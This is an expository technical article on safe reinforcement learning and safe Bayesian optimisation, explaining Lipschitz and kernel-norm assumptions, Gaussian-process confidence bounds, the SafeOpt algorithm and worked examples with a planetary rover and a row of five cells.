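# Safe reinforcement learning under Lipschitz and smoothness assumptions: methods, guarantees and limits

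## Staying within a safety limit that must be learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do while it learns. In the strict version, the agent must respect this limit at every step, including the first, although it does not know beforehand which situations break it. It therefore has to learn which situations are dangerous without entering them. One family of methods makes this possible by assuming that danger changes gradually between similar situations, so that a measurement in a safe situation also bounds the danger in similar ones.

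The problem also arises outside robotics. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers physicians choosing among patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Nobody knows the effect of a new pattern before trying it, and a bad one hurts the patient. The paper proposes starting with patterns similar to those physicians already know to be safe, then moving on to less similar ones.

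### A rover and its slope limit

Researchers in this field have often used a planetary rover as an example. In a simple version, the terrain is divided into squares one metre wide, each of which is a *state*. In each state the rover has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state after each action; on firm ground the rover always reaches the square it was heading for. A *reward* function assigns a number to each state, such as the scientific value of a photograph from that square. States, actions, transitions and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent, here the rover, looks for one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

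An MDP has no constraint to keep the rover off a slope that would tip it over. A constrained MDP adds a cost c and a limit d, and the agent maximises reward while keeping the cost within the limit. Here c(s) is the steepness of square s in degrees and d is 25, so the rover may enter s only if c(s) ≤ 25.

This is only one way to write such a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ones. One of the most popular limits the expected total cost of a run, which would let the rover make one dangerous climb if it kept the cost low enough on flat ground. The survey places the exploration methods that build on the work of Sui and colleagues under a stricter formulation, which requires the cost to stay below a fixed limit at every step with probability 1. An agent that learns the cost from noisy measurements cannot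 quite guarantee that, so these methods offer a probability of 1 − δ instead, for a small δ that the user picks.

Most of the exploration literature also negates the cost, which defines a safety value g(s) = −c(s) and a threshold h = −d. The condition c(s) ≤ d is then equivalent to g(s) ≥ h. From here on, a state is *safe* when g(s) ≥ h, and a cautious estimate of g is a low one. With h = −25, a square of 15° is safe because g = −15, and a square of 30° is unsafe because g = −30. Notation varies between papers. Sui and colleagues write f for g, while *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) writes the condition as s(x) ≥ h.

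*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses a version of the rover problem that assigns safety values to moves rather than squares. The safety value of a move is the height of the square the rover leaves minus the height of the square it enters. With one-metre squares and a slope limit of 25°, the threshold is h = −tan(25°), or about −0.47 m. A step up of 0.4 m therefore counts as safe, a step up of 0.5 m does not, and every descent does. The real rover can climb 30°, so the threshold leaves some margin.

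### Why measurements alone are not enough

Suppose now that g may take any value at any state, regardless of its values at neighbouring states. The rover stands in a set A of squares that it knows to be safe, and it can measure g only where it stands. Two terrains could be identical on A while, outside A, one is flat and the other exceeds the limit everywhere. Both produce the same measurements as long as the rover stays in A, so the rover behaves the same way on both until it leaves. Leaving A breaks the limit on the steep terrain. A method that promises a violation probability of at most δ on every possible terrain must therefore keep the rover inside A for ever with probability at least 1 − δ, even when all the ground outside A is flat.

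Sui and colleagues call safe optimisation without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task". Turchetta and colleagues call the corresponding problem for MDPs impossible, for example when the safety value is discontinuous.

The argument fails in two cases, and methods for safe exploration rely on one or the other. The agent may have a sensor that measures g at a state before the agent reaches it, or an assumption may link untried states to tried ones. That assumption is usually smoothness, though others are possible. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) objected in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that earlier guarantees depended on strong smoothness assumptions and on transitions that were deterministic or known in advance. They instead used analogies between state-action pairs. For example, driving over one patch of sand may resemble driving over another, however far apart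 they are.

### The safe seed

Most of this line of research comes from five works published between 2015 and 2022, all of which make the same two kinds of assumption. They assume regularity, meaning that similar states have similar safety values, and a *safe seed*, a set of states or settings that the user knows to be safe before learning starts. The comparison of the two terrains shows why the agent needs a seed. If A is empty, the agent must enter its first square without knowing whether it is safe.

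The seed can contain a single element. In a test on film recommendations, Sui and colleagues started from one film that the user had given the top rating. For an agent that moves between states, Turchetta and colleagues also require that it can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed. A single state meets this condition if some action leads from that state back to itself.

A small seed can limit what the agent explores, because the agent can only expand outward from it. If a ring of steep ground separates the rover from a second safe plain, the rover will never certify that plain, however good the photographs there would be. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes this weakness in the method of Sui and colleagues and its successors, and presents an algorithm that avoids it. The algorithm needs stronger conditions on the seed (for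 linear constraints, a number of seed points proportional to the number of dimensions), so it is of little help to someone who knows only one safe point.

### Lipschitz constants, kernels and norms

The simplest regularity assumption is a speed limit on change. A function g is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · dist(s, s′)

for every pair of states s and s′. Say that the steepness of the ground changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, so L = 2. The rover measures 15° where it stands. Three metres away the ground can be no steeper than 21°, and five metres away no steeper than 25°, so all of that counts as safe. Six metres away it could reach 27°. That square may well be flat, but the rover has no right to assume so yet.

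The safety guarantee depends on the value chosen for L. If the true constant is 4, ground certified as safe three metres away may already have a slope of 27°, and the rover will drive onto it. If a cautious engineer sets L to 10, the same measurement certifies only the squares within one metre.

A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function can change between two points, but it does not provide a way to combine dozens of noisy measurements. Most of these papers do that with a *Gaussian process* (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurements, the GP describes which shapes of terrain are plausible. After some measurements, it gives a best guess μ and a standard deviation σ for every untried point, and an interval around μ then bounds the unknown value. The user shapes the GP mainly through its *kernel* k(s, s′), which measures how similar two points are, and so how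 much a measurement at one reveals about the other.

Turchetta and colleagues modelled the height of Martian ground with a kernel whose similarity fades over a length scale of 14.5 m. They set the standard deviation of the heights before any measurement to 10 m, and the measurement noise to 0.075 m. A single reading then reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 m at the next square, but only to about 8.5 m at a distance of 14.5 m. Even at 0.9 m, the height is too uncertain to judge a step when the largest permitted step is 0.47 m. The rover needs readings from several squares in a row, which also show which way the ground tilts.

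The kernel also defines a measure of roughness. Each kernel generates a space of functions, the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), in which every function g has a norm ‖g‖. The norm is small for functions that vary gently relative to the kernel, and large for functions that change a lot between points with high kernel similarity. For example, if k(s, s) = 1 for every s, a function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of at least √2 when the similarity of the two points is 0, and at least 10 when it is 0.98. A bound on the RKHS norm therefore rules out sudden jumps, but what counts as sudden depends on the choice of kernel.

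A GP models g as random, whereas the norm bound assumes g is a fixed, unknown function. Under the norm bound, the GP does not have to describe how the terrain actually arose. It is used to calculate μ and the intervals around it, and the bound determines how wide those intervals must be for the results to hold.

### Two different assumptions

The Lipschitz constant and the norm bound are separate assumptions, although "smooth" in these papers can suggest either. Sui and colleagues make both, as do Turchetta and colleagues. The norm bound makes the GP's intervals reliable at each point. Given the lower bound at one point, the Lipschitz constant then gives lower bounds at neighbouring points.

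The two are related in one direction. For a Gaussian kernel with k(s, s) = 1 and length scale ℓ,

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ ‖g‖ · √(2 − 2k(s, s′)) ≤ (‖g‖ / ℓ) · dist(s, s′),

so a norm of at most 30 with a length scale of 15 m gives L = 2. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) makes the same point, that a user who has a norm bound can derive a Lipschitz constant from it. The derived constant is a worst-case figure, and it may be much larger than the true one. The reverse direction fails. Ground whose steepness rises evenly and then levels off at a sharp corner is Lipschitz continuous, but its norm under a Gaussian kernel is infinite, because that kernel's space contains no functions with corners.

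The guarantees hold only if somebody supplies a large enough norm bound or Lipschitz constant before the agent has seen most of the states. The difficulty is in choosing this number rather than in showing that one exists. Sui and colleagues remark in a footnote that every function on a finite set has a bounded norm if the kernel is suitably flexible ("universal"). Every function on a finite set also has some Lipschitz constant, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that many common kernels produce Lipschitz continuous functions with high probability.

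Researchers disagree about whether algorithms should rely on a known Lipschitz constant. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) treats the constant as extra knowledge that an algorithm ought to use, but notes that popular variants compute the safe set without it. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero and colleagues (2022) consider the usual way of exploiting regularity a drawback because it adds another critical setting for the user to get right, and they work directly with the Gaussian process. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues base their guarantee on Lipschitz continuity, and it holds with certainty instead of with high probability. The algorithm in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) still starts with a safe seed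 and extends it through Lipschitz continuity, much as Sui and colleagues did ten years earlier.

### From the way home to Gaussian processes

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), the immediate forerunner of this work, made no smoothness assumption. It began with an objection to existing exploration algorithms, most of which assumed that an agent can always get from any state to any other (ergodicity). This assumption makes every mistake reversible, so it fails for a helicopter that can crash.

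Moldovan and Abbeel called a policy safe at level p if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, a return policy brings it back to its home state with probability at least p. The same return policy has to serve for all the worlds that the agent considers possible. Suppose that the way back leads left in half of those worlds and right in the other half. A way back exists in every world, but the agent does not know which it is, so Moldovan and Abbeel rightly do not count this as safe. They proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that linear programming can handle. The stricter condition is conservative, and in their grid worlds its correction for uncertainty was twice as large as it needed to be.

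The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. At a safety level of 0.98, the rover reduced uncertainty about the height map by 7,680, compared with 3,214 for an explorer with no safety constraint, which drove into a crater and could not get out. At a safety level of 0.70, the reduction was 35,975. A stricter safety level therefore reduces how much the rover learns, but on terrain where it can get trapped, having no constraint can reduce it more.

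This result does not contradict the impossibility argument, because the rover could observe squares before entering them. In the simpler grid worlds, it learned the exact heights of all neighbouring squares each time it entered a new one. On Mars, it started with a satellite map and had a simulated stereo camera whose error grew with distance. In both experiments, the heights of different squares were independent, so measuring one gave no information about the others. Moldovan and Abbeel note that safe exploration usually needs beliefs in which the unknowns are correlated, and their framework allows such beliefs.

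Turchetta and colleagues later simulated the same rover in the same region, but let it climb slopes of up to 25°. Moldovan and Abbeel had allowed only 5°, the steepest slope it could manage without slipping. The safety threshold is an engineering judgement that no learning method corrects.

GPs provide correlated beliefs, and two groups used them for this purpose in 2015. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter et al. (2015) wanted to learn a model of a technical system without taking measurements in its dangerous regions. They trained a GP to separate safe settings from unsafe ones, chose each measurement for the information it would provide, and proved an upper bound on the probability of failure. Sui and colleagues instead looked for the best setting. The function they maximised was also the measure of safety, and they used a Lipschitz constant alongside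 the GP to decide which untried settings were safe. Unlike in Moldovan and Abbeel's problem, decisions do not change the system's state, so the method does not have to ensure that it can return to where it started. This restriction allowed Sui and colleagues to prove that their method converges, which Moldovan and Abbeel had not done for theirs.

Kim and colleagues divide the later literature mainly into work on learning an unknown function, where the agent may test any safe input next, and work on exploring an MDP, where it has to travel to each state it tests. Two of the five central works study the first problem. Sui and colleagues look for the best safe input among finitely many candidates. Bottero and colleagues look for the most informative safe input, and their method also covers continuous ranges.

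In the other three papers, the agent moves through states. Turchetta and colleagues assume that moves always succeed, and have the agent map as many safe states as it can reach and leave again. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) has the agent collect reward while the safety values are still unknown. Budd and colleagues (2020) let the outcome of each move depend partly on chance.

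## Bounding the unknown cost from noisy measurements

After a few noisy slope readings, the rover needs a bound that the steepness of each unvisited square will almost certainly not exceed. The method takes the GP's best guess μ and standard deviation σ for the safety value g at each such square and treats μ − bσ as a lower bound on g, where the designer picks the width factor b. Calculating μ and σ is routine. The guarantee depends on b, which is much larger in the theorems than in the experiments.

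### One update by hand

Suppose the rover has taken t readings. Write y for the list of readings, K for the t × t matrix of kernel values between the measured squares, k(s) for the list of kernel values between an untried square s and each measured one, and λ for the variance of the measurement noise. If the GP's guess before any measurement is zero everywhere, then

μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(s),

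where I is the identity matrix. To start from some other guess m, the user subtracts m from the readings and adds it back to μ at the end. With a single reading y₁ at square s₁, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers:

μ(s) = m + (y₁ − m) · k(s, s₁) / (k(s₁, s₁) + λ)

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, s₁)² / (k(s₁, s₁) + λ).

Take the rover with the 25° limit, so h = −25. Say that its initial guess puts every square exactly at the limit (m = −25) with a standard deviation of 10°, so k(s, s) = 100. The noise has a standard deviation of 1°, so λ = 1, and the kernel value between neighbouring squares is 90. The rover reads a slope of 10° where it stands, so y₁ = −10. For the next square,

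μ = −25 + 15 · 90/101 ≈ −11.6

σ² = 100 − 8100/101 ≈ 19.8, so σ ≈ 4.45.

With b = 2, the slope of the next square lies between 2.7° and 20.5°. The whole interval is within the limit, so the rover can certify the square as safe without entering it. With b = 4, the interval reaches 29.4°, which is above the limit, so the rover has to stay out.

Repeating the reading on the same square hardly reduces σ at the next square. Even with unlimited readings, that σ cannot fall below √19, or about 4.36°, because the two slopes are not perfectly correlated. The rover needs readings from other squares to reduce it further.

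The formula for σ does not contain y, so a reading of 40° would have left the same σ as the reading of 10°. The rover can therefore work out in advance how much uncertainty a reading will remove, but a surprising reading does not widen the interval.

### Keeping the best bound so far

More data never increases σ, but it can lower the bound on g. Suppose the rover takes a second reading on its own square and gets 12° instead of 10°, an ordinary difference for noise of this size. For the next square, the best guess of the slope rises to 12.5°, σ falls slightly to 4.40°, and the interval becomes 3.7° to 21.3°. If the limit were 21°, the square would have been certified after the first reading but would lose its certification after the second, when the rover might already be on it.

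Turchetta and colleagues avoid this by intersecting each new interval with all the earlier ones, and Wachi and colleagues do the same. In the example, the intersection is 3.7° to 20.5°. Squares in the safe seed start with the interval from h to infinity, and all other squares start with the whole number line. Later measurements can never widen a square's interval, so a certified square stays certified.

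Intersecting the intervals is sound if they have a joint guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ every interval, at every square and every time, contains the true value, because the intersection then contains it too. If each interval only has its own small chance of missing the true value, the intersection keeps the most optimistic lower bound. In the example, if the GP's normal distribution is correct, the slope of the next square exceeds the 20.5° bound with probability 2.3% after the first reading. After the second reading, this probability rises to 3.3%, but the rover still relies on the 20.5° bound.

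### Random terrain or fixed terrain

How large b must be depends on what the probability 1 − δ refers to. One possibility is to take the GP literally and suppose that nature drew the terrain from it. Then g(s) follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and b can be small. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved that on a map of n squares

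b = √(2 ln(n t²π² / 6δ))

gives a joint guarantee over all squares and all times. The rover test of Turchetta and colleagues used an area of 120 by 70 metres, which is 8,400 squares. For a map of that size and δ = 0.1, b is about 5.7 after 10 readings and 7.0 after 525.

This guarantee is an average over terrains, so the chance of an error on an unusual terrain may be much higher than δ. Most theorems on safe exploration give a stronger guarantee. They assume the RKHS norm bound, so g is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that safety in control engineering requires this stronger guarantee, because the controller has to work on one particular physical system.

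Neither assumption implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues note that a function drawn from the GP almost surely has an infinite norm, because such functions are rougher than those in the kernel's space. This holds for continuous domains. On a grid of n squares the norm is finite, but the squared norm of a terrain drawn from the GP averages n, so on the map of 8,400 squares such a terrain has a norm of about 92.

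### The bound behind the early guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues take their width from the norm-based theorem of Srinivas and colleagues:

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ), with b = √β_t.

Here B is a bound on the squared norm of g, t is the number of the measurement, and γ_t is the information capacity, the most information t measurements can give about g. If the noise averages zero and never exceeds a known limit, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit rules out Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, although Turchetta and colleagues assume Gaussian noise in their problem statement.

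Put in B = 1, γ_t = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.1. Then ln(100) is about 4.6, its cube is about 97.7, and

β_t ≈ 2 + 300 · 5 · 97.7 ≈ 146,500, so b ≈ 383.

In the worked example, σ was 4.45° at the next square, so an interval of ±383σ would be about ±1,700°, which is too wide to be useful. The rover could not even confirm that the square it stands on is safe. After n readings there, σ is about 1/√n degrees, so the rover would need about 650 readings to show that a 10° slope is below 25°, even if b stopped growing in the meantime.

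The smoothness assumption contributes only 2 of the 146,500. Raising B from 1 to 1,000 would increase b only from 383 to 385. Nearly all of the width comes from the constant 300 and the cubed logarithm, which come from the proof technique. Srinivas and colleagues say they did not optimise the constants in their bounds. They were studying how fast an algorithm learns to collect reward, and for that question the growth rate matters more than the constants.

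### Information capacity

The information in a reading depends on how uncertain the rover was about that square just before taking it. With noise variance λ, a reading contributes

½ ln(1 + σ²/λ).

In the rover example, the first reading contributes 2.3. A second reading on the same square adds only 0.3, one on the neighbouring square adds 1.5, and one far away adds another 2.3. The information capacity γ_t is the largest total that t readings can give, which is the maximum of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all placements of the readings. On a large map, ten readings at squares far from each other give about 23, so the value of 5 in the calculation above was low for this rover.

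Finding the best placement exactly is NP-hard. But Srinivas and colleagues point out that always measuring the most uncertain square collects at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the maximum information. Since σ does not depend on the readings, a computer can simulate this strategy before the rover moves and divide the total by 0.63 to get an upper limit on γ_t. They call the procedure laborious.

The average of σ² at the measured squares, taken just before each reading, is at most a constant times γ_t/t. This average must therefore fall when γ_t grows more slowly than t. If γ_t grew in proportion to t, the slope could be as uncertain before each reading as it was before the first. This happens when the slopes of different squares are unrelated and there are always new squares to measure.

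If γ_t grows more slowly than t, then σ shrinks, but the method requires bσ to shrink. In the norm-based bound, b² is roughly proportional to γ_t, so the average of (bσ)² is of the order of γ_t²/t, ignoring logarithms. The intervals therefore close only if γ_t grows more slowly than √t.

Whether γ_t grows slowly enough for the intervals to close depends on the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel in d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues show that γ_t grows at most like (ln t)^(d+1), which is slow enough. Turchetta and colleagues used a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. For their version of it in two dimensions, the same theorem gives a bound of t^(6/11) ln t. This bound grows slower than t but slightly faster than √t, so it does not show that the intervals close on a continuous plane. On a finite grid they do close eventually, because repeated readings of the same squares add less and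 less information and γ_t ends up growing only logarithmically. With 8,400 squares, it may take a very long time to reach that stage.

### Narrower intervals with the same promise

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a joint guarantee with a much smaller width:

b = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Unlike in the earlier formula, B now bounds the norm rather than its square, and the formula gives b rather than b². Extreme values of the noise must be no more likely than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, a condition that covers both Gaussian and bounded noise. The theorem also sets λ, the noise variance in the GP formulas, to slightly more than 1, in units where k(s, s) is at most 1.

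With B = 1, R = 1, δ = 0.1 and an upper limit of 5 on γ, b is about 5.1 instead of 383, as its formula no longer contains the cubed logarithm or the factor of 300. In a test with 100 candidate points, 30,000 rounds and 25 repetitions, an algorithm with the new width collected clearly more reward than the same kind of algorithm with the old width. On temperature readings from office sensors, the two performed equally well. For the temperature test, Chowdhury and Gopalan set γ to 1 by cross-validation (trying values on earlier data) instead of calculating it.

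Fiedler and colleagues remove γ from the formula. The proof by Chowdhury and Gopalan first produces a quantity that depends on the squares the agent actually measured, and then replaces it with the worst case over all possible squares. Fiedler and colleagues leave out the replacement:

b = B + R √(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ), where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and λ.

With λ = 1 and the same B, R and δ as before, ten readings on one square give b ≈ 3.6, and ten readings on unrelated squares give b ≈ 4.4. The agent can calculate b from its own data, whereas the published growth rates for γ omit the constants needed to calculate a value. But b isn't known until the data are in, so a designer who wants to prove beforehand how many measurements exploration will take still needs γ.

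The 2021 formula is unsafe when λ is much smaller than the real noise variance. Suppose g is zero everywhere, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the user sets λ = 0.01. After one reading, the formula with B = 1 and δ = 0.1 gives a half-width of 0.33 at the measured point. The noise alone pushes μ further than that from the true value in about 74% of runs, although δ = 0.1 is supposed to limit this to 10%. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* fixes this case by replacing R with R/√λ and rescaling the determinant. The two versions agree at λ = 1. The paper also derives a narrower bound from a 2012 doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, but the difference is negligible in practice.

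The norm matters much more in these newer formulas. B = 1 is an optimistic choice for a terrain that varies as much as the GP expects, because the typical terrain on the map of 8,400 squares has a norm of about 92. With a B that covers this norm, both formulas give a b of more than 92. Now that the loose constants are gone, the main obstacle is the norm bound, and Fiedler and colleagues leave to future work a general way of deriving one from engineering knowledge.

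### The widths in the experiments

None of the three central papers used a proven width in its experiments. Turchetta and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues set β = 2 throughout and define b as √β, so their intervals extend 1.41 standard deviations on each side. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also sets β = 2 but defines b as β, so the same setting is more cautious there, with intervals that extend two standard deviations on each side.

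A square is wrongly certified only if g lies below the lower end of the interval, so the relevant risk is one tail of the bell curve, about 7.9% for b = 1.41 and 2.3% for b = 2. These figures hold if the GP describes the terrain correctly and the square's lower bound is exactly at the threshold, and the risk is smaller for squares with more margin.

| Source of the width | What g is | b | Promise |
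|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, norm-based | fixed, squared norm at most 1 | 383 | joint, 90% |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | fixed, norm at most 1 | 5.1 | joint, 90% |
| Fiedler and colleagues, λ = 1 | fixed, norm at most 1 | 3.6 to 4.4 | joint, 90% |
| Srinivas and colleagues, random terrain | drawn from the GP, 8,400 squares | 5.7 | joint, 90% |
| Bottero and colleagues, experiments | drawn from the GP | 2 | per step, 97.7% |
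| Turchetta and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues, experiments | drawn from the GP | 1.41 | per step, 92.1% |

The first four rows are for ten measurements, with the values of γ, R and δ given above.

Turchetta and colleagues aimed for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. They write that a guarantee over many steps makes the rover conservative, because each step beyond the known safe set uses up part of a "probability budget" for failure. They also wanted to show that less cautious settings can be safe in practice. Bottero and colleagues give the same reason and add that the norm in the proven formulas is hard to estimate.

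The two guarantees differ greatly over a long run. A joint guarantee with δ = 0.1 means that at least nine runs in ten contain no violation. A per-step guarantee limits only the risk of each step, and these risks add up. The simplest way to get a joint guarantee from a per-step one is the *union bound*, by which the probability of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the probabilities of each. Turchetta and colleagues ran their rover for 525 iterations. If we count one new square per iteration, the sum is 525 · 0.079, or about 41, and even with b = 2 it is about 12. Both sums exceed 1, so neither gives a useful limit on the probability of a violation.

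Violations can be rare even when the bound is vacuous. The rover attempted no unsafe move in the test. If each of the 525 steps had carried an independent 7.9% risk, this result would have been practically impossible, so the typical step must have been much safer than the worst case. But the test covered only one stretch of Mars, and its result does not give a figure for the risk on another.

Their reason also explains only part of the gap. If the GP model is right, spreading a total risk of 10% evenly over 525 entries requires b ≈ 3.6, and the joint guarantee for all 8,400 squares at the 525th reading requires 7.0. Either value would make the rover slower to certify new ground than b = 1.41 does, perhaps much slower, but both are far below 383. Most of the excess comes from the particular theorem available in 2016.

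In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues object to constant widths. They argue that the noise level, the norm bound and δ each have a clear meaning, whereas nobody has shown how to derive a constant β from properties of the real system. A method that uses a constant β loses every guarantee that rests on the proven formula. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of the method of Sui and colleagues and its variants used such a heuristic width.

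The per-step guarantee is also limited to terrain drawn from the GP. For a fixed terrain with a norm of 5, the true value at an untried square can lie five standard deviations below μ, even when the measurements contain no noise. An interval with b = 2 then misses that value on every run, rather than on 2.3% of runs.

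## Enlarging a safe set when any point can be tested

Once the agent has lower bounds on g at the points it has measured, it can enlarge its safe seed. This is easiest when it may test any certified point next, without having to travel there. Sui and colleagues solved this case in 2015 with an algorithm called SafeOpt. Many later methods, including some for rovers, reuse parts of it.

SafeOpt searches a finite set of settings for the one with the highest value of g, and it must never test a setting whose value is below h. The function g is thus both the objective and the safety measure. This suits film recommendation, where a bad film does harm only because the user dislikes it, but it suits robots less well, because a controller that tracks its target closely may also overshoot dangerously. Later versions use separate functions for the objective and for safety.

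### One round of the algorithm

At the start of each round, SafeOpt has a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on g(x) for every setting x. It computes these intervals from the GP, using a width factor large enough for a guarantee that covers all of them jointly, and intersects each new interval with the earlier ones for the same x.

SafeOpt first updates the certified safe set. A setting x joins the set if some setting x′ that already belongs to it satisfies

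l(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two. By Lipschitz continuity, the left-hand side is a lower bound on g(x).

Most certified settings are not worth measuring, so the algorithm next picks out those that are. A *possible maximiser* is a certified setting whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set. Every other certified setting is worse than one the algorithm already has. An *expander* is a certified setting x for which

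u(x) − L · d(x, x″) ≥ h

for at least one setting x″ outside the certified set. This is the certification rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one. If g(x) turned out to be as high as its interval allows, the agent could certify x″.

SafeOpt then measures whichever maximiser or expander has the widest interval, updates the GP and begins the next round. When the run ends, it returns the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

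The expanders keep the search from settling too early. Settings near the edge of the safe region often have low values, because the edge is where g approaches h. An algorithm that measured only promising settings might never measure these, and so might miss a better region just beyond them. SafeOpt's drawback, according to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), is that it expands the safe set in all directions, even those already known to be suboptimal. Still, using expanders takes less work than measuring everywhere, and *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adopts them because they let the agent ignore much of the region it has certified.

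### Five cells in a row

In this example, five cells lie in a row, 1 m apart, with true values of 2.5, 1.9, 1.4, 0.65 and −0.1. The threshold is h = 0, so only the fifth cell is unsafe. The first cell is the seed. Before any measurement, the GP's interval for each cell's value is [−5, 5]. We assume for simplicity that measuring a cell narrows its interval to the true value ±0.2 and doesn't change the other intervals. The values of neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.75, so L = 1 is a valid constant.

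SafeOpt measures the first cell and obtains the interval 2.3 to 2.7. The certification rule then gives a lower bound of 1.3 for the second cell, 0.3 for the third and −0.7 for the fourth, so the second and third cells join the safe set. Their intervals are equally wide, so SafeOpt could measure either next. Suppose it measures the third, whose interval becomes 1.2 to 1.6. The fourth cell now has a lower bound of 0.2 and joins the safe set, but the fifth has a lower bound of −0.8 and does not.

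SafeOpt then measures the second and fourth cells. The fourth cell's interval is 0.45 to 0.85, and even the upper bound is too low to certify the fifth cell, since 0.85 − 1 is negative. No expanders remain, and the certified set contains exactly the four safe cells. The seed is the best of these, so exploration found nothing better in this example.

With L = 2, the first measurement certifies only the second cell. That cell's interval is 1.7 to 2.1, and 1.7 − 2 is negative, so the third cell is not certified. Because the upper bound of 2.1 is above 2, more measurements might still certify it. SafeOpt therefore keeps measuring the second cell until the interval is narrower than ±0.1, then stops expanding with two cells in the safe set. Even perfect measurements would not have certified the third cell, because the second cell's true value is 1.9, and 1.9 − 2 is also negative.

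With L = 0.5, the first measurement gives the fifth cell a lower bound of 2.3 − 2 = 0.3. SafeOpt immediately certifies this unsafe cell and may well test it next, since its interval is as wide as any other. L = 0.65 is also below the true value of 0.75, but it causes no violation in this example because SafeOpt certifies the same four cells as with L = 1. A run without violations therefore does not prove that L was large enough.

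### The largest region within reach

No safe method can promise to find the best setting overall, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best setting it could hope to reach. Suppose the agent knows g to within ε on a set S. In one step it can enlarge S to

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : g(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

Repeating this step from the safe seed S₀ until it adds no new points gives the largest reachable safe set, R̄_ε(S₀). In the five-cell example with L = 1, this set consists of the first four cells when ε = 0, but only the first three when ε = 0.5, because 1.4 − 0.5 − 1 is negative.

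A safe region cut off by unsafe settings never belongs to this set. If the rule certifies x from x′ with a valid L, every setting at least as close to x′ as x must also be safe, including those on the straight line between them. A chain of such steps therefore cannot cross unsafe settings. If the row of cells continued with values of 0.6, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7, the ninth cell would be the best, but SafeOpt would never test it because the unsafe fifth cell lies in the way.

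Even safe cells that are connected to the seed through other safe cells may never be certified. If every cell in a long row had a value of 0.8, the rule with L = 1 would certify nothing beyond the seed, since 0.8 − 1 is negative. With cells 0.5 m apart, it could certify the whole row, but the agent would have twice as many cells to work through. The reachable set thus depends on the function, the grid and the L that the user supplies. With L = 2, the reachable set in the original example has only two cells, so SafeOpt can meet its guarantee in full and still miss half of the safe cells.

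An algorithm that learns g only to within ε and generalises through L alone cannot certify a setting outside R̄_ε(S₀). Sui and colleagues state this limit for every algorithm that learns g to within ε, but the norm bound also constrains g at untested settings, and the same paper describes a variant that uses this. The variant certifies a setting if either the Lipschitz rule or the lower end of the setting's own GP interval puts it above h. It expands the safe set more aggressively and is less sensitive to the choice of L.

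### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes a valid L, a valid norm bound, noise that averages zero and stays within a known limit, and a non-empty seed of safe settings. Two things then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting that SafeOpt tests is safe, and from round t* onwards the setting it would return has a value no more than ε below the highest value in R̄_ε(S₀). The number t* is the smallest positive integer satisfying

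t* / (β γ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²),

where β is the square of the width factor b, γ is the information capacity, both taken at t*, and σ is the limit on the noise.

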